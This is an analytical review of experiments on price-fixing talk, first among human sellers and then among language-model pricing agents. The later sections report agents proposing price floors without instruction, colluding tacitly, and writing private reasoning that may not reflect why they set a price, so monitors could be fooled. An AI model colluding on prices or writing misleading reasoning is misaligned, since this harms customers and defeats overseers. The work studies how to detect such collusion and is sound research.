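Sellers had good reason to be vague, because investigations led to a fine in 83% of cases when they had talked explicitly and in 43% when they had only hinted. Explicit messages fell from 17% of the total in a cartel's rounds before a fine to 7% in the three rounds after it, and hints fell from 32% to 14%. The average price also fell, from 7.92 to 6.73.

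Vague talk did not raise prices. Andres and colleagues divided the 50 markets with fines according to how much explicit talk they had, and then divided each half by the amount of vague talk:

| Average price (number of markets) | Less vague talk | More vague talk |
|---|---|---|
| **More explicit talk** | 7.46 (11) | 6.66 (14) |
| **Less explicit talk** | 6.62 (14) | 5.81 (11) |

Prices were about 0.8 lower where there was more vague talk, whether or not there was much explicit talk (p = 0.05 and p = 0.09). The more likely explanation is that sellers write "higher!" when prices are low and nobody has agreed on anything, which would make vague talk a sign that a cartel has failed to form. It seems unlikely that hinting at higher prices made sellers cut them.

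Andres and colleagues suggest that hints may still have helped keep prices up. In earlier experiments, sellers who couldn't talk gradually lowered their prices towards the competitive level, while these sellers kept theirs at the round 1 level. But this experiment had no markets without chat, so we can't tell whether the hints, the rest of the conversation or something else kept prices up.

Prices could also stay high without any agreement. With fines, the average price was 5.71 in the rounds the expert judged free of a cartel. If all three sellers charge 6, each earns 160, which is 0.75 on the collusion index, and customers pay twice the competitive price.

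### Two sellers who first said whether they wanted to talk

Andres and Bruttel, in a 2024 discussion paper, used a two-seller experiment to study what sellers know about each other's willingness to collude. The cheaper seller served the whole market, and sellers with the same price split it. At the competitive price of 1, each earned 5 points a round. At 10, the price that maximized their joint profit, each earned 50, but a seller that undercut to 9 earned 90 and left the other with nothing.

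The 151 pairs played ten rounds without talking. The program then asked each seller privately whether it wanted to chat about prices. If a chat window opened, the pair had five minutes to talk before playing another ten rounds. They could not talk again after that, so the prices in the later rounds could not have influenced what they said, as they might have in the three-seller results.

Andres and Bruttel varied two things, giving four combinations. In some markets, the window opened only if both sellers had said yes, and opening it counted as forming a cartel, whatever they wrote. In the others, it opened regardless of their answers, and fines depended on what the sellers wrote and then charged. The program also either showed each seller the other's answer or hid it.

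The opening rule, under which a seller risks a fine just for being in the chat, was meant to change the wording. It gives sellers no reason to watch their words, and all 14 chats under it were explicit. Under the content rule, where the fine depended on what sellers wrote, 25 chats were explicit, 35 were vague, and 4 pairs wrote nothing. Some of this difference arose because reluctant sellers could chat only under the content rule. Among pairs in which both sellers had said yes, 14 of 14 chats were explicit under the opening rule and 13 of 17 under the content rule. A one-sided Fisher exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the evidence that sellers guarded their words is weaker here than in the three-seller markets.

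A program sorted the chats by treating each one as its own group, then repeatedly merging the two groups with the most similar vocabulary until two clear clusters remained. One stood out for "agreement", "equal", "profit" and various numbers, and the researchers labelled it explicit. The other stood out for "high" and smileys, and they labelled it indirect. This method works without knowing the joint-profit price beforehand, but someone still has to interpret each cluster from its words.

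In the markets where the window always opened, average prices over the last ten rounds were as follows, with the number of markets in brackets:

| Sellers' answers | Explicit chat | Vague chat | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes, shown | 9.75 (6) | 6.13 (2) | none |
| At least one no, shown | 4.97 (5) | 5.82 (13) | 3.20 (3) |
| Both yes, hidden | 8.06 (7) | 5.40 (2) | none |
| At least one no, hidden | 9.14 (7) | 6.48 (18) | 8.50 (1) |

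Weighted by the number of markets, these averages come to about 8.15 after explicit chats and about 6.15 after vague ones. When the program kept the chat window closed because a seller had declined to chat, prices averaged 5.54 in the markets that showed sellers' answers and 5.80 in those that hid them. Sellers who only hinted at higher prices thus charged little more than sellers who couldn't talk, which is evidence against the idea that hints keep prices up.

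A regression on all the markets gives a similar result. With controls for whether both sellers wanted to talk, whether they saw each other's answers and whether they wrote anything, explicit chat was associated with prices 1.71 points higher (standard error 0.80, p = 0.04, 95% interval about 0.1 to 3.3). Chat that wasn't explicit was associated with prices 0.30 points higher (standard error 0.58), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression accounts for only 18% of the variation in prices.

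Sellers still chose whether to be explicit, and those who did may have been keener to collude from the start. Where the content of the chat counted, about three quarters of the pairs who had both wanted to talk did so explicitly, compared with about a quarter of the rest. The random variation in the opening rule should have solved this problem, but its effect on prices was unclear. Among pairs who had both said yes and knew that they both had, the average price was 9.41 under the rule that encouraged open talk and 8.84 under the other (p = 0.17), with eight markets under each rule.

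### Assent

Two sellers who have both written "10" have the same number in mind, but each still has to decide whether to trust the other. Andres and Bruttel borrow a model in which a seller suspects that its rival may be playing tit-for-tat, which means starting with the high price and then copying the other seller's last move. With ten rounds to go, their payoffs imply that the seller should cooperate only if it thinks this is at least 63% likely. A named price is weak evidence about that probability, but a sign that the rival wants the deal may raise it.

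The six pairs who saw that both had wanted to talk, and then talked explicitly, fit this well. They averaged 9.75 out of a maximum of 10, with hardly any variation between pairs. Seven pairs who had also both wanted to talk, but had not seen each other's answers, averaged 8.06. With vague chats included, the averages were 8.84 and 7.47, and the difference was not quite significant even in a one-sided test (p = 0.09).

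One result fits less well. When the window opened only if both sellers consented, an open window already meant that the other seller had said yes, so displaying the answers added no information. Yet sellers averaged 9.41 with the display and 7.84 without it. Either people need to see consent stated explicitly, or the groups of eight and six markets are too small to support much of a conclusion.

Agreement in the chat is hard to find by searching for words. In the three-seller experiment, "yes" was the most common word both with and without fines, although prices and cartel activity differed greatly between the two conditions. To interpret a "yes", we need to know what it answers, because it could be accepting a price proposal such as "All 9" or answering an unrelated question such as "Is anyone else hungry?"

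A proposal that nobody takes up is a poor predictor of a cartel. In nine markets with fines listed by Andres and colleagues, sellers chatted but never formed a cartel, even though in several of them someone tried to coordinate, explicitly or indirectly. Andres and colleagues tentatively suggest that sellers accept a proposal at once when they have nothing to fear and hesitate when agreeing could cost them money. So the same named price may be a weaker signal in a market where sellers know they are being watched.

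*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) offers a rough comparison from outside markets, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In pairs of people, players cooperated in the next decision 84.2% of the time when the text contained an acceptance of an agreement, 3.9 percentage points more than when it did not. These pairs cooperated 81% of the time overall, so acceptance had limited room to make a difference.

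### Open refusal

In *Eturas* (2016), a case cited by Andres and Bruttel, the EU's Court of Justice treated even passive participation in a collusive discussion as unlawful unless the firm clearly opposed the plan or publicly distanced itself from it. The court reasoned that a firm that hears its rivals' plans and stays in the market will presumably take them into account.

The two-seller experiment gives some evidence that refusal matters. When the chat opened even though at least one seller had said no, prices averaged 5.24 if the program displayed the refusal and 7.28 if it hid it (p = 0.01). These averages come from 21 and 26 markets, so they are more reliable than those for explicit chats alone. The display plausibly caused the difference, because the researchers assigned it at random and sellers refused about equally often either way.

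When the refusal was displayed, sellers who could chat did no better than the 5.54 that sellers averaged with the chat window closed. But the refusal did not restore competition. Two sellers who both charge 5 earn 25 each, or 0.44 on the collusion index, so tacit collusion can survive an open refusal to talk.

After explicit chats, the average price was 9.75 when both sellers had seen that the other wanted to talk, 9.14 when one or both had refused but the refusal was hidden, and 4.97 when a refusal was displayed. A detector reading only the chat would put all three groups in the same category and miss the refusal, because the seller had clicked a button and the program had displayed the answer outside the chat.

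The figure of 4.97 is an average of five markets whose prices varied widely (standard deviation 2.90). A rough 95% interval for the average runs from 1.4 to 8.6, so explicit talk after a displayed refusal may be harmless or may still raise prices a good deal. The regression cannot settle this because it adds the same 1.71 for explicit talk whether or not anyone has refused. It predicts an average of about 7.2 for these five markets. Andres and Bruttel also did not preregister their hypotheses about displaying the answers, so the effect needs to be replicated with more markets.

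Clicking "no" in the experiment also differs from public distancing, which in court requires a firm to reject the plan itself, usually after hearing it. The sellers answered before they knew which opening rule applied, and a yes could expose them to automatic fines, so some may have declined to avoid a fine even though they were willing to collude. The experiment didn't test a seller who reads "let's both charge 10" and answers "I won't take part". It also didn't test what happens once sellers learn that a refusal clears them. A cartel could then begin each conversation with a refusal.

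### How far the results carry over

In a later meta-study, *Communication and collusion in oligopoly experiments*, Andres and Bruttel (2025) reanalysed the original data from a range of laboratory markets. They used a partly automated method to find topics in the chats, including those researchers mention most often, which are agreements, joint benefit, threats of punishment, and promises or trust. Only agreements on specific behaviour affected the rate of collusion.

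This makes it less likely that the result on explicit talk is specific to one market design. It also suggests that overseers should look for an exchange rather than individual words. Among human players, the best-supported marker of collusion is one seller proposing a specific future price or price rise and the other accepting it. A named price without a reply is weaker evidence, and a "yes" without a proposal is almost no evidence.

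Vague talk about higher prices is a poor predictor of what sellers will charge, but it can show that they would like to collude, which may matter to lawyers even if prices never change. If a seller openly refuses to discuss a price, the overseer should be less suspicious but should still check whether the seller then charged that price.

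## Promises, threats and talk of punishment

Two sellers who have agreed on a price can still cheat by undercutting each other to win customers. They may promise not to, threaten to retaliate, or complain afterwards. Lawyers look for this kind of talk, and real cartels produce it. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) quotes a document from a European case about wood pulp. Finnish producers offered to respect a Spanish firm's dominance in Spain if it raised its prices abroad. If its prices stayed low, they would "reconsider their policy as to sales in Spain". A word list would probably miss this threat to compete in the Spanish firm's home market.

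### How large a threat has to be

Suppose two sellers each earn 50 per round while both charge the agreed price. A seller that undercuts earns 90 once, and after that both compete and earn 5 each per round. These profits come from Andres and Bruttel's two-seller market, but here the market has no fixed end. As before, δ is the weight a seller puts on profit one round ahead, and it is lower if the market might close before then.

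Keeping to the agreed price for ever is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, or 50/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 90 now plus 5 in every later round. A seller therefore keeps to the price if

$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 90 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 50 ≥ 90 − 85δ, so δ must be at least 40/85, or about 0.47. In general,

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^{D}-\pi^{M}}{\pi^{D}-\pi^{N}}$$

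where πᴰ is the profit from undercutting, πᴹ the profit at the agreed price and πᴺ the competitive profit.

A milder punishment needs a more patient seller:

| What the rival does after a cut | Lowest δ at which undercutting doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| Competes for ever | 0.47 |
| Competes for two rounds, then returns to the agreed price | 0.57 |
| Competes for one round, then returns to the agreed price | 0.89 |
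| Matches the cut from 10 to 9 and stays there | 0.89 |

In this market, "If you cut, I'll match you" deters only a seller that cares almost as much about the next round as about this one, even though it is worded as a threat. Deterrence is harder with more sellers. If three sellers shared the same customers, even a threat to compete for ever would work only if δ, the weight a seller gives the next round relative to this one, were at least 0.65. With five sellers, δ would have to be at least 0.80.

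A threat also has to be believable. A threat to charge the competitive price forever is believable, because once both sellers charge that price, neither gains by raising its price alone. The theory requires sellers to expect a punishment but not to write it down, so experiments are needed to find out whether written threats predict collusion.

### A game in which only a harsh threat works

Cooper and Kühn designed a short game in which this condition matters. Two players each choose a low, medium or high price, see the result, and choose again. Each cell shows a player's own payoff:

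| Own price | Period 1: rival low | Period 1: rival medium | Period 1: rival high | Period 2: rival low | Period 2: rival medium | Period 2: rival high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| **Medium** | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| **High** | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

Period 2 represents all later rounds of a long market. In Cooper and Kühn's (2009) draft of the paper, those rounds are together worth δ/(1 − δ) times the profit of one round. When both players choose the same price, the period 2 payoff is twice the period 1 payoff, so the discount factor δ is two-thirds.

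Two players who charge the high price throughout each earn 60 in period 1 and 120 in period 2, for a total of 180. A player that cheats by charging the medium price in period 1 earns 114 in that period. Its total is 234 if both charge the high price in period 2 and 204 if both charge the medium price, and either is more than 180. It loses by cheating only if both charge the low price, which gives it a total of 144. A credible threat in this game is therefore a threat to charge the low price. Carrying it out also costs the player who was cheated, since both then earn 30 in period 2 instead of 120.

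The players were 346 students at Case Western Reserve University, who met a new opponent in each of up to 20 rounds. They played the first ten rounds in silence, and by round 10, 86% chose the low price in period 1. From round 11, what they could write depended on their group:

| Group | Messages allowed | High prices in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages (64 students) | None | Stayed rare |
| Price menu (68) | A proposed price for period 1, picked from a list | Rose at first, then almost vanished |
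| Penalty menu (74) | The same, plus proposed period 2 prices if the players kept or broke the deal | Rose at first, then fell to 12% |
| Chat before play (64) | Free text before period 1 | Fell until round 17, then recovered to 72% |
| Chat before and between periods (76) | Free text before each period | High throughout |

### What threats and promises predicted

Two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses independently coded all 622 free-text conversations. They distinguished explicit threats, which named the low price as punishment, from implicit threats, which did not specify the punishment. The coders agreed less on vaguer markers, with a kappa of 0.76 for explicit threats, 0.62 for promises of trustworthy behaviour and 0.53 for implicit threats.

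Almost every conversation contained a price proposal, and among students who could chat only before play, 98% of pairs agreed on a price. So a proposal followed by acceptance, the best marker of collusion in the human experiments on price talk, could not identify the players who would cheat. Explicit threats were a better signal, since players cheated 10% of the time when a conversation contained one and 35% of the time when it didn't.

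Some of that gap could come from other differences between the conversations. Cooper and Kühn therefore ran a regression that controlled for the other kinds of message, the agreed price, the round, and how both players had behaved during the silent rounds. It gave these changes in the probability of cheating, in percentage points:

| Message | Cheating by the player who received it | Cheating by the player who sent it |
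|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | −26 | −40 |
| Promise of trustworthy behaviour | −5 (not significant) | −19 |
| Appeal to mutual benefit | −9 (not significant) | −7 (not significant) |

Promises predicted what their senders would do but had no clear effect on the players who received them. Cooper and Kühn don't claim that sending a message changed the sender's behaviour, because a player may plan a message and a price together. An overseer can use messages to predict prices without knowing whether the messages affect them, but a regulator needs to know this to judge whether banning threats would lower prices.

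Money explains much of the pattern. Players who had sent or received an explicit threat, or sent a promise, lost 27.7 points on average by cheating, while everyone else gained 23.5.

The estimate for received threats is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 6 to 45 points. It held up in several alternative regressions, though in the most demanding one it was significant only at the 10% level and so large that Cooper and Kühn call it implausible. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the standard errors treat the 64 students as independent even though they played each other in just three sessions, where a habit of making threats could have spread.

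Searching for threats would also miss most collusion, because they appeared in only about 14% of these conversations. Given the cheating rates of 10% and 35%, this suggests that roughly four in five players who kept to their agreement did so without any explicit threat. In the first two rounds of chat, when high prices were already common, only four players received a threat.

### Threats that were too weak

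Students with the penalty menu could have picked the same threats from a list, and 24% of pairs did threaten a punishment, a larger share than in free chat. But in 90% of these threats, the punishment was charging the medium price. Under that punishment, cheating earns 204 and keeping the deal earns 180, so a player who believed the threat should still have cheated. Of those who received a threat, 65% broke a deal to charge the high price, compared with 56% of the rest.

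Cooper and Kühn's abstract says that credible threats do not occur in this treatment, which is nearly true. They don't know why players chose such weak punishments. Players choosing from a list may have picked a familiar price, since medium was the usual choice in period 2 during the silent rounds. In free chat, every explicit threat named the low price.

A detector that counted threats would have rated the penalty menu as more collusive than free chat, even though high prices were collapsing under the menu. To avoid this error, the detector would need to compare the threatened punishment with what the recipient could gain by cheating. This comparison is easy with a table of payoffs but difficult in a real market.

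### Talk after cheating

In theory, collusion should break down if players can talk after one of them has cheated. Both would then earn more by returning to the high price than by carrying out the punishment, so they should agree to skip it. If players expect this, the threat of punishment no longer deters them from cheating.

The students often forgave cheating. After one player had cheated, at least one of the two proposed the high price for period 2 in 89% of conversations, and both players charged it in 64% of the pairs where it was proposed. Of the players who had been cheated, 65% charged the high price in period 2, compared with 45% in the group that couldn't talk between periods. The group that could talk between periods still colluded the most, although only 1.7% of its opening conversations, about five in total, contained explicit threats.

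Cooper and Kühn think players were afraid of being told off. Of those who had been cheated, 73% rebuked the cheater, and one wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Implicit threats also cut the recipient's probability of cheating in this group by 25 percentage points, perhaps because players took them as a warning of abuse.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The 56 students who never received a rebuke cheated on 2% of their agreements, while the 20 who did cheated on 49%. But people receive rebukes for cheating, so grouping the students this way produces much of that gap. Among the 20, cheating rose slightly to 52% after they were rebuked. Fear of a first rebuke may have restrained the others, but the experiment didn't measure it.

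A rebuke is good evidence that two players had a deal and that one of them has just broken it. But deals were most reliable in the market where players could rebuke each other. An overseer who counts rebukes can therefore find the markets where collusion is breaking down and miss those where players are afraid to cheat.

### Follow-ups and a contrary result

When Cooper and Kühn used a three-period version of the game, the results in period 1 were the same. When players using menus could revise their proposals over several turns, they reached agreement far more often but did not collude more. Adding a menu message between the periods also made no difference, and in a similar experiment they cite, by Andersson and Wengström, it reduced cooperation. Since neither menu let players insult each other, these results fit the idea that rebukes increased collusion.

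The 2025 meta-study by Andres and Bruttel found an effect only for agreements on specific behaviour, whereas Cooper and Kühn found one for threats. The two findings are compatible if threats matter mainly after sellers have agreed. Nearly all of Cooper and Kühn's chatting pairs had a deal, so the remaining differences between them had to come from something else. In a market where many groups never agree, whether a group agreed would explain most of the variation. This explanation is plausible but untested. Until someone reproduces the effect of threats in a different game, an accepted price proposal deserves more weight than a threat.

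### Language models in an auction with chat

Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions in which language models could message each other. Each game had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Agents submitted sealed bids and asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own profit and described an optional messaging system like WhatsApp. They did not mention coordination, but they told agents that others were responsible for strategy and risk checks, which may have made the models less cautious.

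Sellers tried to fix prices in at least some games, whichever model they ran on. They proposed minimum asks, took turns winning and asked each other not to undercut. A seller running on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, "We must stay firm and not undercut."

Mazur doesn't count these messages. Instead, a model judge, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and gave an "illegality score" out of 10. The table shows the share of games that scored 7 or more:

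| Model | Share | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% | Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |
| o4-mini | 62% | Grok 3 Mini Beta | 30% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 57% | DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| o3 | 51% | GPT-4o | 23% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 47% | Grok 3 Beta | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | | |

The scores include conduct that has little to do with price-fixing. One seller running on DeepSeek R1 proposed a minimum ask of 66 when its cost was 65. The judge gave this game 10 out of 10 with that proposal as part of the evidence, although a sale at 66 would have earned the seller a profit of only 1.

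In some games, Mazur stopped sellers from writing to other sellers and buyers from writing to other buyers. In one of these, a seller told a buyer, "Bid 50. I set ask 14. Trade at 32. Undercut others." The judge also gave this game a 10. Private deals of this kind may well break the rules of a sealed auction, but a seller that offers a buyer a lower price than its rivals is competing. The judge did badly here at distinguishing a cartel from bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

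Mazur also says that sellers enforced their price floors. The published messages contain requests, complaints and calls for "firmer commitment", but no seller states what it will do if another undercuts. By the standard of Cooper and Kühn's experiment, these are proposals and appeals rather than threats. It is also unclear whether the messages raised prices. A seller running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the group had pushed prices from 66 to 83, but Mazur gives no comparison with games without chat, and buyers' and sellers' valuations varied.

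The simulations have not been peer reviewed, and Mazur doesn't report how many games each model played. The messages themselves are good evidence that language models can propose price floors without being instructed to. The simulations provide only weak evidence about which models do this most, and no evidence that it raised prices.

### Other markets with an open channel

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared prices with and without messages between sellers. The market had five sellers with costs of 80 and five buyers who valued each lot at 100, which made the competitive price 90. All the sellers ran on GPT-4.1. The average trade price was 90.52 (95% interval 88.06 to 92.87) in ten sessions where sellers could message each other and 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) in ten sessions where they could not.

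The channel may have raised prices by about 3, but the intervals overlap. Sellers that could talk made less total profit, 451 against 613, although that difference is uncertain too. A higher margin with a lower total profit means they sold fewer lots. The researchers conclude that communication increases collusion, but they rely mainly on high asking prices and on a model judge's ratings of the sellers' reasoning. If sellers hold out for prices that buyers won't pay, any attempt to collude is failing.

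The strongest threats in this experiment came from the instructions. Some sellers read a message from their chief executive saying they would be "decommissioned" if they didn't keep profit margins healthy. Their average trade price rose to 96.26, and was almost the same, 96.16, when an overseer could also read their messages and restrict them. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that these sellers may have been reluctant to lower their prices rather than colluding. A detector that searched the whole log for threats would have predicted high prices well, even though these threats were not between sellers.

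The overseer could also limit every message to five characters. Some sellers then sent "~" or "↓", which the researchers interpret as proposals to hold or lower prices. Promises and threats don't fit in five characters, so a detector based on them would show less collusion whatever happened to prices.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether agents that talk about acting together also punish cheating. Their agents, running on the small model Qwen3-8B, traded an asset on private information. Large orders moved the price against the traders, so a cartel would keep its orders small. When each trader could send one message per period, between 79% and 84% of messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat.

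To test whether traders would punish cheating, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared the other trader's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so any difference came from the forced move. The other trader never responded. The test could detect punishment, because traders instructed to punish did respond. But untrained traders earned no more than they would under competition, so they had no cartel to defend. The result shows that this model proposes cooperation without backing it up with punishment, but stronger models may behave differently.

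Promises also need to be checked against behaviour. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes logging each seller's announcement, recording whether the seller kept it, and calculating how much it reduces uncertainty about what the seller does next. A score of zero would mean that promises carry no information about the seller's next action. The paper contains predictions, not results, so it can't yet show whether language models keep their promises.

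Agents may also write about collusion itself. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) simulated a two-seller market in English and Portuguese and found that communication amplified the agents' emergent behaviour. According to the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*, that behaviour included imitating concerns about collusion. A message that warns against price-fixing could be a real refusal or an imitation of one, and a search for the word "collusion" would flag both.

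### When threats mislead

The timing of a threat changes its meaning. In Cooper and Kühn's free-chat group, threats became more common over the rounds, first while cheating was rising and then while it was falling. An overseer who saw the increase halfway through could not have known whether the deals were about to collapse or recover. A threat made before anyone has cut a price may be supporting a deal. If a seller makes the threat after a cut, there was probably a deal, but customers may already be paying less, and the overseer has to see whether the price goes back up.

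A seller may complain about another's pricing even if the two never had an agreement. In one of Mazur's games, a seller wrote that another's "aggressive pricing" was hurting all sellers. The seller it criticized may have broken an agreement, or may have simply been competing without ever joining one.

Agents can also enforce a high price without exchanging messages. Tran and Yu trained small models to set prices against a rival that often undercut them. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the resulting agent charged about twice their cost, matched a 10% price cut in full, and made that cut unprofitable. They had no way to send each other threats. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, language models bidding in repeated auctions also coordinated without communicating when there were few bidders and competed when there were more, consistent with the incentive condition.

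Honest businesses often threaten each other. A fuel wholesaler may write to a station it supplies, "If you order less than 40,000 litres, your discount ends." This is a penalty clause between a seller and its customer. A manager may warn a colleague that a price cut would start a price war, which is a forecast, not a threat to a rival. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses price-war worries in agents' private plans, which are also forecasts. A shop's public promise to match any lower price is harder to classify, because it offers customers a bargain but also signals to rivals that undercutting will gain them little.

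A threat is therefore much stronger evidence of collusion when one rival warns another to keep its price up or face a punishment that would cost it more than it would gain by cheating. Even then, the false-positive rate is unknown, because Cooper and Kühn's experiment included no threats from firms that weren't colluding.

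## What agents write in their private reasoning

Most sellers that run on language models explain their thinking before they choose a price, so they leave text to examine even when they cannot message each other and so leave no threats or promises. This reasoning trace looks like the record of motives that Harrington found missing in cartel cases. Rivals can't read it, so an agent has no reason to use it to bluff them.

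An overseer can rely on an agent's private reasoning only if it contains the reasons that set the price, which researchers call being faithful, and if those reasons differ between colluding and honest agents. For example, "I'll stay at 1.80 because a cut would start a price war" may be a faithful account from a seller that has no deal with anyone.

### Why a trace may leave out the real reason

A language model writes its reasoning before its price, and the reasoning can influence the price because each piece of text depends on everything before it. The instructions, the price history and habits from training can also influence the price, even if the model doesn't mention them.

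Researchers test faithfulness by adding a known influence to the prompt, such as a hint in an exam question that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint mattered, and they check whether the trace mentions it. Lee and Park cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%. They also cite Lanham and colleagues, who found that larger models can produce less faithful reasoning. These tests weren't about pricing, so the rates may not apply to pricing agents.

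Asking the model directly is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude, the answer was no, although GPT-4 agents charged well above the competitive price in their market.

Newer models, such as GPT-5.2, reason internally before they answer. Any explanation they then write on request is a separate text, so an overseer needs to know which of the two they are reading.

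### Two prompts and the fear of a price war

In Fish and colleagues' market, two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its private plans and insights. It rewrote the plans and insights before setting a price.

Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, followed by one of two endings. The "profit prompt" told agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The "volume prompt" encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". This reminder gave agents no new information. When the researchers asked 20 fresh agents with the profit prompt whether a lower price would sell more, all 20 said yes.

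Each prompt had 21 runs on GPT-4. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the volume prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the joint-profit price of 1.92. Agents with the profit prompt charged substantially more (p < 0.00001), sometimes more than the joint-profit price, and their combined profits came close to the maximum.

The researchers then split all the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". Agents given the profit prompt wrote 49% of all sentences but 60% of those 239, so they mentioned price wars about 1.5 times as often per sentence as the other agents.

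An agent that mentions a price war might be planning to start one. To check, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each of the 239 sentences with the average of four sentences like "Avoid a price war" and the average of four like "Start a price war", and 221 were closer to avoidance. The method also sorted 14 test sentences correctly, but only six of them were new, because the other eight had been used to define the two averages.

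Two agents in each of 42 runs wrote a plan in each of 300 rounds, and fewer than 1% of these 25,200 plans mentioned a price war. A monitor searching for that phrase would have flagged almost none of the plans, even though the agents were charging their customers far too much.

### Changing what an agent wrote

Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation to test whether the sentences expressing worry themselves raised prices. They reset a finished run to a point just before one of rounds 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence, erased its insights so that they couldn't contradict the new plan, and let it choose a price. They then compared this price with the agent's price in the original run.

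Three sentences about avoiding price wars, such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", gave 3,024 comparisons across 42 runs, each with two agents and 12 rounds. Four sentences about undercutting the rival gave another 4,032.

| Implanted text | Change in price, all runs | Profit prompt | Volume prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
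| Undercut the rival | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

All six changes are statistically significant. A rise of 0.039 is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices.

Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, but it would have pushed them the same way in both tests. Prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. The comparison is with the original run rather than with a neutral implant, so we can't separate the contribution of the worry about price wars to the 0.039 from that of the missing notes.

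Implantation therefore shows that what an agent writes in its notes can change its next price in the direction a human reader would expect. No experiment with people can show this, because researchers cannot reset a manager and replace their thoughts.

Implanting sentences in the agents' plans doesn't show that fear of price wars explains the high prices. The implanted sentences are worded as instructions, and a model trained to follow instructions might obey "Avoid drastic price drops" whether or not it expected a price war. A sentence that only described the risk would be a better test. The researchers also measured a single price early in the game, while the high prices they wanted to explain came in rounds 251 to 300. And since so few plans mentioned price wars, the written sentences can't be the main cause of the high prices.

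Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the profit prompt already tended to avoid price wars without writing about it, which would explain why the implant changed their prices less. A more mundane explanation, which fits both rows of the table, is that agents that already charge more have less room to raise prices and more room to lower them. If Fish and colleagues are right, monitors could miss the fear of price wars where it matters most, because it would most affect the agents that don't need to write it down.

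The agents also had little retaliation to fear. With the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next round, and by about 2 cents eventually if the first cut lasted. With the volume prompt, the next-round cut averaged only 0.2 cents. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments, but punishment this mild would hardly deter a seller that expected it. An agent's written fear of retaliation can help keep its price up even when little retaliation would follow.

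### More worry without higher prices

For a third prompt, Fish and colleagues took the volume prompt and told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, this should make future punishment less of a deterrent and lower prices. The average price in 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 under the volume prompt, even though a plan was 1.8 times as likely to include concern about a price war (p < 0.001).

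These agents wrote about price wars at least as often as the agents with the profit prompt, yet they charged lower prices, like the agents with the volume prompt. An overseer who ranked the three groups by how often they mentioned price wars would have put these agents at the top. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model write about it more.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the search with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found 1,610 sentences about price wars in what appear to be 42 runs. That is nearly seven times as many as GPT-4 wrote in the same number of runs, although DeepSeek's prices were lower. A threshold set on one model's writing would not work on the other's.

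The experiment then included three attempts to lower prices. One added to the prompt a warning that an antitrust regulator was watching the market. Another subtracted an unannounced charge from sellers' profits when prices stayed above the competitive level. The last added a third seller that picked random prices close to the old competitive price.

The paper reports that all three interventions reduced price-war language, because the number of sentences fell from 1,610 without any intervention to 503 with the warning, 670 with the hidden charge and 160 with the extra seller. But each intervention had only 14 runs, fewer than the baseline. The count per run fell from about 38 to 36 with the warning and 11 with the extra seller, but rose to 48 with the hidden charge, so the hidden charge seems to have increased price-war language.

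The next table counts only sentences about avoiding a price war. Its index is calculated like the collusion index, but with prices instead of profits. The counts in the top row are estimates from the paper's rounded percentages.

| | Profit prompt: index | Sentences per run | Volume prompt: index | Sentences per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 0.57 | 30 | −0.17 | 11 |
| **Warning** | 0.24 | 24 | −0.04 | 24 |
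| **Hidden charge** | 0.08 | 46 | −0.09 | 13 |
| **Extra seller** | −0.37 | 4 | −0.57 | 5 |

Without any intervention, sentences about avoiding price wars are a good marker of high prices. The agents with higher prices wrote nearly three times as many of them. With the hidden charge, agents given the profit prompt wrote even more of these sentences while charging close to the competitive price. One group of their sentences was about maintaining stable coordination around $1.47, the competitive price. An overseer reading those plans would probably have suspected a cartel, even though customers were not being overcharged.

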